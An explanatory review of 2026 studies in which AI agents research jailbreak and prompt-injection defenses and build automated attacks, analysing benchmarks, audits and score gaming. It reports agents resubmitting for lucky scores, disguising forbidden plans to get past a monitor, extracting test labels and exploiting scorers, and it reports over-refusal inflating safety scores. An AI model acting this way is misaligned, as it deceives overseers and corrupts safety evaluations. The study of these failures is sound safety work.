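An AI agent that does research by lowering an attack success rate depends on the same attack sets, judges and refusal checks as a human researcher, but it can help test a hundred ideas in two days. The most direct evidence on how such research turns out comes from a study Chen and colleagues published in August 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellowship program. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. These included jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

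### The research loop

Each run begins with four agents that survey the literature. Five research agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. Each one repeats four steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, chooses a method, and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
2. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that train on benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers.
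3. The agent's program trains the target model on one GPU for about half an hour.
4. A separate evaluator tests the trained model. The agent posts the scores and code to a forum, where the other agents can build on them.

The agents know which benchmarks count and how the untrained model scores on them, but they never see the test questions.

For each benchmark, the evaluator works out how much of the possible improvement, called the headroom, a method achieved:

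$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^{\text{base}}}{1 - s_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here s_b is the trained model's score on benchmark b, and the version marked "base" is the untrained model's score. A perfect score is 1. If the benchmark's score is one minus the ASR, the formula gives the fraction by which the ASR fell. Closing 70% of the headroom would lower the ASR from 50% to 15%. A negative value means training made the model worse.

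The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, it scores zero, so an agent can't get a high score by focusing on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

A capability gate then checks whether the training damaged the model's general abilities. It uses short versions of three standard tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions exactly. The gate rejects a model only if its 95% confidence interval on some test lies entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model can lose about 11 percentage points and still pass. Models trained with the best methods against jailbreaks, prompt injection and three other failures lost between 9.5 and 12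 points on the instruction-following test. Chen and colleagues say that the gate rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

### The jailbreak and prompt-injection tests

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimize | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, and stored attack prompts from JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Prompt injection | Open Prompt Injection, and two sets of attacks from Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |

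Like HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests. Tensor Trust's attacks come from an online game in which people tried to get past each other's prompts. InjecAgent hides instructions in the output of an AI agent's tools.

Nearly all of these are static attacks, and Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks static. Optimizers such as PAIR and GCG produced some of the JailbreakBench prompts, but they were run against other models, and the evaluator only replays the results. In tests by Jain and colleagues, such replays mostly failed on new models. The attacks also don't adapt to the agents' changes to the target model, so a better score may only mean a wider gap between measured and worst-case ASR.

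### Results of optimizing one benchmark

To measure the effect of requiring agents to improve several benchmarks at once, Chen and colleagues scored one team on Open Prompt Injection alone. They then retrained the target model with the team's best method and tested it on the other prompt-injection benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimized) | 70.9% |
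| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues concluded from the two Tensor Trust results alone that the method was specific to one benchmark's surface features. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), includes a chart with the InjecAgent result, which doesn't fit that conclusion because the improvement carried over almost completely. A likely reason for the difference is that Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in data the model is processing, while Tensor Trust's attackers try to persuade a model to reveal a secret. The training apparently made the model more resistant to the first kind of injection but had almost no effect on the second.

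InjecAgent is also the held-out benchmark in the main experiments. A team that checked this method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that it generalized and missed that the model had become easier to break with extraction attacks.

In the larger, jailbreak version of the experiment, three teams of eight agents all worked on Phi-4-mini, and each team optimized a different benchmark. They proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them, of which 405 passed the gates. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

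Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three scores that the team had not optimized. The average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of the three scores in that average is the share of harmless requests the model answers, according to a caption in the blog version of the study. The average can therefore hide changes in jailbreak resistance. For example, a method that raised both unseen jailbreak scores by 0.1 and lowered the harmless-request score by 0.2 would show no average change. In this study, one score rose and two fell for each team, so every winner did worse than the untrained model on at least one of the two unseen jailbreak tests, though some of the declines may be small enough to be noise.

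The results are good evidence that improvements on one static jailbreak benchmark don't reliably carry over to others. However, the results come from one small model and only three winning methods, which may have won partly by luck.

### Raising scores by refusing more

Over-refusal lowers the attack success rate (ASR), so an extra check rejected any model from the jailbreak teams that answered fewer than 58% of a set of harmless requests. The table shows how much of the headroom each team closed on the benchmark it optimized.

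| Benchmark | Methods that passed the refusal gate | Methods that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

One rejected model answered only 6% of the harmless requests. Refusing 94% of all requests at random would by itself close 94% of the headroom. Without the gate, such methods would have led both leaderboards.

The gate limits over-refusal, but a model can refuse up to 42% of the harmless requests and still pass. An agent could therefore gain points by increasing refusals up to that limit.

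### Results of optimizing several benchmarks

Results were much better in the main experiments, where the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom across the ten failures, including 79% for prompt injection and 67% for jailbreaks. These scores are geometric means in which each benchmark counts for at most 100%, so a score of 79% over three benchmarks requires at least 49% on each. The method that won on Open Prompt Injection alone would have scored zero under this rule because it made the model worse on extraction attacks.

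For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, which was not part of the score. Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained. The jailbreak method, for instance, worked on both Phi-4-mini and the larger Olmo-3-7B.

Beating an untrained model is a weak test, though, and most of the held-out benchmarks are also fixed sets of questions. Chen and colleagues also used held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so those scores are slightly inflated for the chosen methods. The result for all ten failures avoids this problem because it uses the top method on each leaderboard, whatever its held-out score.

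For comparison, 28 human safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom. But the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison shows how much an agent can gain by repeatedly checking a score, but not how much of that gain comes from fitting the benchmarks. In further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

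### Petri audits

The strongest test in the study was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behavior from another. A judge rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. For jailbreaks, the auditor is instructed to make a clearly harmful request in a new disguise, such as a role-play, a hypothetical or a claim of authority. A clear refusal scores 1, and concrete help scores 8 or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

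Chen and colleagues ran audits of one, three and five turns. At each length, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. This also held for the larger models. On prompt injection, the average rating in three-turn audits fell from 8.7 to 2.1. No agent had optimized against these audits, so the improvement is good evidence that the models learned more than how to handle the benchmark prompts.

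The audits are more demanding than a static test but much weaker than a full adaptive attack. The auditor writes new prompts for every conversation, so a model can't pass just by resisting a known list, and in the longer audits the auditor can react to the model's replies. But it stops after at most five turns and does not build on attacks that worked in earlier conversations. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, had hundreds of queries to improve its best attempts. Petri's average rating also reflects a typical conversation, while an attacker can keep using whichever prompt works best.

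Chen and colleagues do not report testing any of the finished models with an attack optimized against it. Such a test would be practical because the models are small and the agents submit full weights, which are all GCG needs. The refusal direction, an internal signal linked to refusing, is an obvious target because the agents' jailbreak defenses combined safety training with edits to it. Derya and Sunar broke JBShield with an attack that suppressed the model's tendency to refuse. Nobody has reported whether a similar attack works on the agents' models, so their worst-case ASR is unknown.

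The auditor may also share blind spots with the research agents, since all of them are Claude models. Across the ten failures, 41% of the proposed methods trained on adversarially disguised prompts, such as ones with a jailbreak suffix or a false premise. If Claude models tend to invent similar disguises, the audit prompts are closer to the training data than they appear. Repeating the audits with another company's model would help settle this.

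Audits can also mislead if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily Petri transcripts can be told apart from real use. The transcripts' realism win rate averaged 4.6% in audits for reward hacking, and rose to 32.8% when the auditor had system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. But the extra realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated. Test recognition is probably a minor issue for the small models in the main experiments, since Chen and colleagues rated visible signs of it in two larger open models at 1.000 and 1.002, on a scale where 1 means no sign.

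### Leaderboard position and audit results

If agents were improving the models in general, methods with higher benchmark scores should also do better in audits. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures by auditing methods from different points on the leaderboard, using 100 three-turn conversations per method. The table gives average ratings, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
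|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came in the bottom half of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, reaching the middle-ranked method accounted for 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle-ranked method, and the difference between them was well within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked deception method had passed the capability gate and slightly raised its benchmark score, but in the audit the model it produced was significantly worse than the untrained model.

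Agents may have been fitting the benchmarks during the second half of the rise in scores. Chen and colleagues also suggest that small models trained for half an hour may already have been about as safe as they could get, or that safety was still improving too slowly for the test to detect. For prompt injection, the rating scale may also explain the result, since 2.1 is already close to the minimum of 1. That can't explain the deception result, where the rating was still above 5. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

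In another experiment, agents could train only methods that a judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, after the same amount of searching, the best of these methods closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the best method found without the restriction. But it did worse than the unrestricted method in the audit, where its model was barely better than the untrained one. On power seeking, the best methods with and without the restriction both closed 41%, but the surprising one did much better in the audit. In neither case did the benchmark score predict which method would do better in the audit.

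### Using the audit as the score

Chen and colleagues also let agents optimize directly for the audit score. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. After each submission, Petri ran 548 conversations with the new version and rated it on ten kinds of harm. The score combined how many of the ten ratings had improved and by how much. Additional checks rejected models that became incoherent, showed signs of recognizing the test, got significantly worse on any of the ten, or refused harmless requests more often.

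The gates rejected 73 of the 340 scored versions of GLM-4-32B, and 69 of those failed the gate for over-refusal. The best accepted version scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0, and every version that scored between them also failed the over-refusal gate. On requests for help with causing harm, the best accepted version closed 9.4% of the headroom and the best rejected one 43.2%. On Qwen2.5-72B, 12 rejected versions outscored the best accepted one, and all of them refused too much.

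The audits rated each conversation from 1 to 10 for unjustified refusals. The untrained GLM model averaged 1.01 and the highest-scoring version averaged 1.87. An average of 1.87 could mean that the model refused a completely harmless request in about one conversation in ten. That is far less extreme than refusing 94% of all requests, but this version's score was more than twice the winner's.

Both winners still improved on all ten kinds of harm, and the average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen. But the agents had optimized these ratings for a week, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The same applies to a trial in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while the released model reached 72% on the same audit.

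### Rule-breaking by the agents

After the runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approves code. Some cases involved more than one kind.

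Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None is among the methods the study reports as its best. The monitor may have missed some cheating, especially if an agent didn't mention it in its reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

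The monitor behind the 2.4% figure looks for broken rules, and an agent can fit a benchmark without breaking any, so the figure does not measure how often a better score failed to make a model safer. An agent can keep whichever honest method scores best, as the designers of many broken image defenses did. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor generalization in the single-benchmark experiments to the choice of benchmark, not to cheating.

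### The weak-to-strong researcher

Agents had gamed their score in more inventive ways in an earlier Anthropic experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

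Here a is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, a_weak is the weak model's accuracy, and a_strong is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, and Wen and colleagues found several ways in which they exploited the test:

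- On math problems, the most common answer was usually correct, so an agent could choose it and ignore the weak model.
- On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, or worked out which AI model had written each program and how often that model was right.
- Agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score, and used it to train the next one.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

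The last trick works because each test question had only two possible answers, so the agent can learn the right one by changing its prediction and checking whether the score rises or falls. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model can reach 80%. Changing one prediction raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.005 if the new prediction is right, and lowers them by the same amounts if the original was right.

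Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they fixed some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder or different problems of the same kind didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because those problems contained the same patterns. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so those entries don't explain the 0.97.

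Legitimate methods also varied in how well they transferred. The best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method scored 0.75 on math but made coding worse. One of the agents' methods produced no significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Wen and colleagues recommended using several datasets during the search and new ones for the final test, much as the August study later did.

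### The Arcadia Impact runs

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, ran similar experiments and described them in August 2026. Teams of four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours at a time, and a leaderboard ranked their submissions. In some runs, the agents spent much of that time exploiting noise in the score. One task was to teach a model groups of made-up concepts. The researcher in charge first thought all the agents had stayed on task, but one had decided the differences between its best scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions to get a lucky result.

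The problem was worse when AI judges scored a piece of writing. The agents noticed that the same text could get very different scores, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the text had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try something new, changed the scoring and supplied a different draft, but each time the agents soon went back to resubmitting. Agents in a second run, which used a different Claude model, did the same. The task may have encouraged this behavior, because it told the agents to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance.

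A third task was closer to testing a defense. The agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular trigger switches on) that would survive further training. The test used a single fixed fine-tuning attack to try to remove the backdoor, and also checked the model's general abilities. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the test could no longer show which methods were better.

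The agents kept working, building harder tests and stronger fine-tuning attacks and using them to improve the backdoors. They eventually found a training method whose backdoors survived random fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new team also decided that the test was too easy and built stronger attacks.

The Arcadia team considered this its most successful task and thought the agents did better research because they had no score left to raise. Two runs of one task are too few to establish that explanation, but they show that agents can notice when a static attack has become uninformative and replace it without being told to. Other agents in the same system, however, kept resubmitting work in the hope of a lucky score.

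## Automated attackers as evaluators of defenses

At Arcadia Impact, agents replaced a fixed attack that had become too easy with stronger ones of their own. If agents can do this reliably, a research loop could score each new defense by having another agent try to break it. People have so far written most adaptive attacks by hand, which is hardly practical for the hundreds of methods a team of agents can produce in a few days.

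In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues presented an early program for automatically attacking image defenses. The program builds adaptive attacks from reusable parts, such as a loss function, a stand-in for a non-differentiable layer and a search method. It tries many combinations on the defense under test and keeps the best, whereas AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. But the program can only combine parts already in its library, so a defense that can only be broken with a new part would still look robust.

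### AutoAdvExBench

A language-model agent could in principle write the missing part itself. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents do this. An agent gets a defense's code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions that stay within the bound. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones. A program can check this without a judge.

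To collect real defenses, the benchmark's designers searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 that described distinct defenses and had public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work. The 46 papers with working code supplied 51 implementations. The other 24 defenses come from a Google self-study course, which presents published defenses in versions that are as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

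General-purpose coding agents of the time broke none of the 75 defenses, so the designers built a specialized agent. The table shows how many it broke with each of two models.

| Model | Course exercises (24) | Research code (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 6 or 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

The paper gives both 6 and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code. With either figure, the model that did better on the exercises did worse on the research code, so choosing an attacker by its results on the exercises would have meant choosing the wrong one.

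The agent works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it turned 31 of the 51 research defenses into a working function from image to prediction, made 22 of those differentiable, and then attacked 13 successfully with FGSM and 11 with PGD. Some of the early failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

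Gradient masking caused many of the later failures. In one case, the agent handled a non-differentiable step by inventing a gradient that added up the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could run PGD but never found the right fix for the gradients.

As an evaluator, this agent would have passed 40 of the 51 defenses. An automated researcher whose defenses it scored would have earned credit for masking gradients, and even for writing code that is awkward to run. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defenses, but giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

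These scores come from models released by early 2025. Agents have since become much better programmers, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current agent could do.

### Claudini

*Claudini* (2026), first published in March 2026 and later revised, describes newer agents with a different task. Instead of breaking one defense, they improved the algorithms that people use to attack language models. These algorithms need the model's weights. They search for a short string that, when added to a prompt, makes the model produce an output of the attacker's choice. If x is the string and t₁, t₂, … are the words or word fragments of the desired output, the algorithm tries to lower

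$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_i \log p\big(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, x,\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

The loss is zero when the attacked model is certain to produce the target output. Here a language model writes the program that searches for the attack text, whereas in attacks such as PAIR it writes the text itself.

The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with 33 published attack methods and their scores. It proposes a new method, runs it within a fixed compute budget, reads the result and tries again. People step in only if it gets stuck or starts to cheat.

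The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks messages against a safety policy. The agents developed their methods on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested the methods on 40 requests the agents had not seen. The table compares the best method from each of two independent runs with three earlier methods.

| Method | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out ASR |
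|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

The agents' two methods had the highest training loss of the five, but they did far better than the others on new requests. TAO, which fitted the training request most closely, did worst on new requests.

The 80% is probably a little too high. For each run of 100 versions, the researchers reported the one with the highest ASR on the 40 test requests, and choosing the best version on the test set favors lucky results. But I-GCG was also the best of 33 methods, and two runs that arrived at very different algorithms both beat it by a wide margin. An appendix lists the first run's method with an ASR of 40% instead of 75%, without explaining the difference.

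In a second experiment, the agents developed algorithms to make three small, undefended models output random sequences. The researchers then used these algorithms against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which was trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithms made it print a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, even after automatic tuning. Printing a word is simpler than AgentDojo's tasks. Still, the agents had never worked with this model or with prompt injection, so the improvement was not specific to the models they practiced on.

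The agents mostly recombined existing methods and adjusted their settings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on random sequences when it started with all 33 methods, but 2.12 when it started with only one, even though it could search the internet. An automated attacker may therefore do much worse against a new kind of defense with no published attacks.

### How the attacking agents gamed their score

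In the first run against the OpenAI model, the agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 of its 189 versions and spent the rest of the run exploiting the score. It made the string longer than the rules allowed, tried one random seed after another, and got around the compute budget by starting each search from the previous best string. In the small tests that guided the search, the best legitimate version had a training loss of 1.19. Seed searching reduced this to 0.60, and reusing old strings reduced it to 0.03. None of these tricks helped on the held-out requests.

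The held-out requests exposed that trick, but a held-out test of the same kind missed another. In the random-sequence task, the input string was longer than the required output, and within eight attempts an agent based on GPT-5.5 found that it could put the desired output into the starting string. Its held-out loss was 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the best agent that did not use the shortcut. The shortcut worked just as well on new random sequences because they had the same flaw. The problem appeared only when the task changed. On MetaSecAlign, the version with the shortcut did worse than the best older method, while the same agent's best version without it beat the older methods.

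Another GPT-5.5 agent discovered that a Claude agent was running on the same machines and began to build on the Claude agent's solutions. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

Gaming of this kind rarely produces a false claim about an attack, because anyone can run the attack and see whether the target fails. It matters more when the attacker is used to evaluate a defense. If the attacker spends half its time lowering its own loss, it finds fewer real attacks, and the defense's robustness score comes out too high.

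### Surviving automated attack as a minimum bar

*Claudini* argues that every new defense should have to withstand attacks developed through automated research, and that claims of robustness are otherwise not credible. The proposal is affordable, since the Claude runs used a $200 subscription and five GPUs, plus larger machines for the final tests.

This is a reasonable minimum standard because a defense that fails it has certainly been broken, but surviving is weaker evidence of robustness. The team regards its results as a lower limit on what research agents can do, because its agents could only run complete attacks, while a human researcher would also test half-formed ideas. The standard would also be too low if it included only gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable on text and broke most of their twelve defenses by other means.

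### AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used automated search to improve both their probes and the attacks on them. The probes are small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs, building on those with the best scores.

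A language model generated the attacks by disguising each harmful request as part of a story. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and Gemini's reply was at least as harmful as the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This rule excluded stories that had become harmless.

At first the attacker had ten turns per request, and after each turn it learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had given harmful help. Kramár and his colleagues compared this with making ten independent first attempts. They ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests and used the share of first attempts that succeeded to estimate the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If 4 of the 20 first attempts succeeded, for example, that chance would be 89%. Repeating the first attempt did better than learning from feedback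 at every number of turns above one. The comparison favored the learning attacker, because an estimate based on only 20 first attempts per request is too low on average.

The team therefore kept only the first turn. AlphaEvolve then improved the attacker's instructions, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Repeating the attempt still worked better than giving the attacker feedback, except when the attacker also saw examples from other runs, and then feedback was better by a negligible margin.

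Jain and colleagues found the opposite. Their attackers succeeded only when they could see their earlier attempts. This may be because their first attempts almost never worked, so repeating them gained little, whereas one in five first attempts succeeded in the Gemini experiments. The attackers and tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess. But before crediting an attack's success to adaptation, an evaluator should compare it with plain repetition using the same number of attempts.

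In early runs, AlphaEvolve also exploited its scoring program, which counted a missing reply as a success, by sometimes producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The team changed the rule to count missing replies as failures. Such errors make a defense look weaker than it is, whereas the more common problem is that an attack misses existing weaknesses. Kramár and his colleagues found that surprises like this were common, and they recommend starting with short runs and tracking measurements that the search does not optimize.

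Their work on the probes shows why those extra measurements matter. AlphaEvolve started from a standard probe design and tried about 2,500 designs. Its score did not include jailbreaks. The table gives error rates on the test data for the standard design and two designs from the search.

| Design | Overall weighted error | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
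| Early in the search | 2.9% | 42.3% | 28.1% |
| Final | 2.5% | 11.3% | 27.6% |

The search lowered the overall error and the share of story attacks missed, but the final design missed over four times as many known jailbreaks as the original. Part of this increase may come from the threshold for flagging a request, which the team set separately for each design. Even so, someone watching only the search's own score would not have noticed the increase.

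### Defenses that revise themselves

Several defenses from 2026 automatically collect attacks that got through and use them to update themselves, without retraining the underlying model.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a library of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of published attack methods and typical harmful replies, and searches the internet for new material. The system checks both prompts and replies. If the reply check catches a jailbreak that the prompt check missed, the system adds the prompt to the library. When the library started empty, the detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. With a full library, the system detected 93.9% of attacks on the model ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta.

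That figure comes from existing collections of attacks. Some of these attacks use feedback from the model behind the guardrail, but fooling that model is a different task from evading the guardrail. Detection was 100% on two attacks with fixed templates and between 70% and 77% on PAIR, which writes new text for each request.

The defense in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) stores rules instead of examples. When a jailbreak succeeds, a language model describes its method, such as a role-play within a role-play, and writes a rule against that method that applies to any topic. The memory starts empty, so the reported attack success rate includes attacks that succeeded before any rules existed. One model decides during operation whether an attack succeeded, and another scores the final results. Using separate models makes it harder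 for the defense to fit the final scorer's errors, though both models follow the same scoring instructions.

Hu and Hooi report that the defense withstands an adaptive attack that combines several disguises to avoid triggering the rules. They chose this attack themselves, as JBShield's designers chose theirs. If the system's classifier labels a prompt harmless, no rule applies to it and the system learns nothing from it, even if the reply is harmful, so an attacker who finds a way to get that label could keep using it. GuardrailAgent similarly learns only from attacks that its second checkpoint catches.

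*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, a defense for AI agents that use tools. After each round of attacks, a language model sorts the failures into those that lead to changes in the agent's written security policy and those that lead to rules blocking particular actions. The next round tests the revised defense. The team used half of the attack tasks for these revisions and kept the rest for the final test.

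The table gives ASRs for harmful instructions sent directly to the agent. One adaptive attack refines its prompt using the agent's responses, and the other spreads the harmful goal over several harmless-looking requests. For each column, the second row shows the best result among three handcrafted defenses.

| Defense | Static | Refined prompt | Spread over requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
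| Best handcrafted | 36.1% | 30.1% | 24.1% |
| HARD, policy only | 16.9% | 27.7% | 4.8% |
| HARD, policy and blocking rules | 12.1% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

The full version of HARD cut the static ASR by 54 percentage points, but cut the refined-prompt ASR by fewer than ten. (The paper's text gives a static ASR of 15.4% instead of the table's 12.1%.) Against the refined-prompt attack, HARD beat the best handcrafted defense by about three tasks out of 83, which could easily be chance. Against the attack spread over several requests, the version without blocking rules did better than the full version. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the rules catch superficial patterns, which leaves fewer failures to learn a general policy from.

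In the first row, the adaptive attack succeeded about half as often as the static one on the undefended agent. It should never do worse, because an attacker who can refine a prompt can also send the original. If both tests used the same tasks, as the percentages suggest, the adaptive search was performing badly, and the low adaptive ASRs are weak evidence that any of the defenses work.

Both adaptive attacks come from AgentCanary, a benchmark that shares three authors with HARD. HARD also uses the same judge to identify failures during revision and to score the final test, so it could have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

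The choice of model for writing the revisions also mattered. In a test with false instructions planted in the agent's memory, revisions by GPT-5.5 cut the ASR from 63.9% to 20.3%. The agent remained as useful as before on ordinary tasks, but under attack it completed only 7.2% of users' tasks, down from 57.8%. An evaluator who measured usefulness only without an attack would have missed this drop.

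### When the attacker becomes the target

Suppose a research loop scores each defense by the success rate of an automated attacker, which studies the defense and produces the best attack it can find within its budget. The attacks differ between defenses, but the procedure that produces them stays the same. If the loop keeps the defenses with the lowest scores, it selects for robustness and also for anything else that makes this procedure fail. FGSM also computes new images for every network, and training against it still produced networks that resisted FGSM but not other attacks.

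A fixed compute budget could produce this result without any cheating. Suppose an attacker has enough compute for 200 independent attempts on a model, each with a 1% chance of success. The attacker then has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A new defense runs the model ten times for every input but does nothing else to make an attack harder. The same budget now covers only 20 attempts, and the attacker's chance of success falls to 18%. The extra compute does protect against an attacker with that budget, but one with ten times as much would again have an 87% chance.

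Other weaknesses could have the same effect. Breaking a defense might require an attack method that the attacker's library lacks, or the defense's replies might mislead the attacker about which attempts came close. These weaknesses can arise without anyone planning them. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize Petri audits directly, the highest-scoring versions refused too much.

HARD offers some direct evidence of the problem, since its large gain was on the kind of attack used to revise it. A fair test would train defenses against one strong automated attacker and then attack them with a different one. The gap between the two attackers' success rates would show how much of the improvement was specific to the first attacker.

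If the attacker improved along with the defense, the defense would not be tuned against a fixed attacker, but scores from different days would be hard to compare. A later defense might have a higher ASR only because the attacker had become stronger. The loop would have to save old defenses and retest them against each new attacker. It would also have to save old attacks, in case a later defense is vulnerable to one that the current attacker no longer tries.

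Reserving a second attacker for the final test would help if it fails in different ways from the first. Using another company's model may not be enough. In the random-sequence experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same attack algorithm with slightly different settings. Human attackers would probably be more independent, since the contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues broke scenarios that automated search had not.

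## Arguments about whether the precedent applies to automated research

Testing every result with a second attacker costs time and money, so it matters how far a research team can trust a low attack success rate (ASR) without one. Nobody has yet reported attacking the jailbreak defenses from the study by Chen and colleagues as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked human-designed ones. The case for distrust therefore rests on precedent, and it needs four premises:

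1. An agent can lower the ASR of a static test cheaply.
2. Many methods lower that ASR without lowering the worst-case ASR.
3. These methods are easier to find than real robustness, so a search that keeps the lowest scores mostly finds them.
4. Nobody can tell the difference until someone makes a serious attempt to break the result.

Lowering a static score is cheap. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour per agent in model fees and paid human researchers $150 an hour. Averaged over the ten alignment failures, an agent reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of the run.

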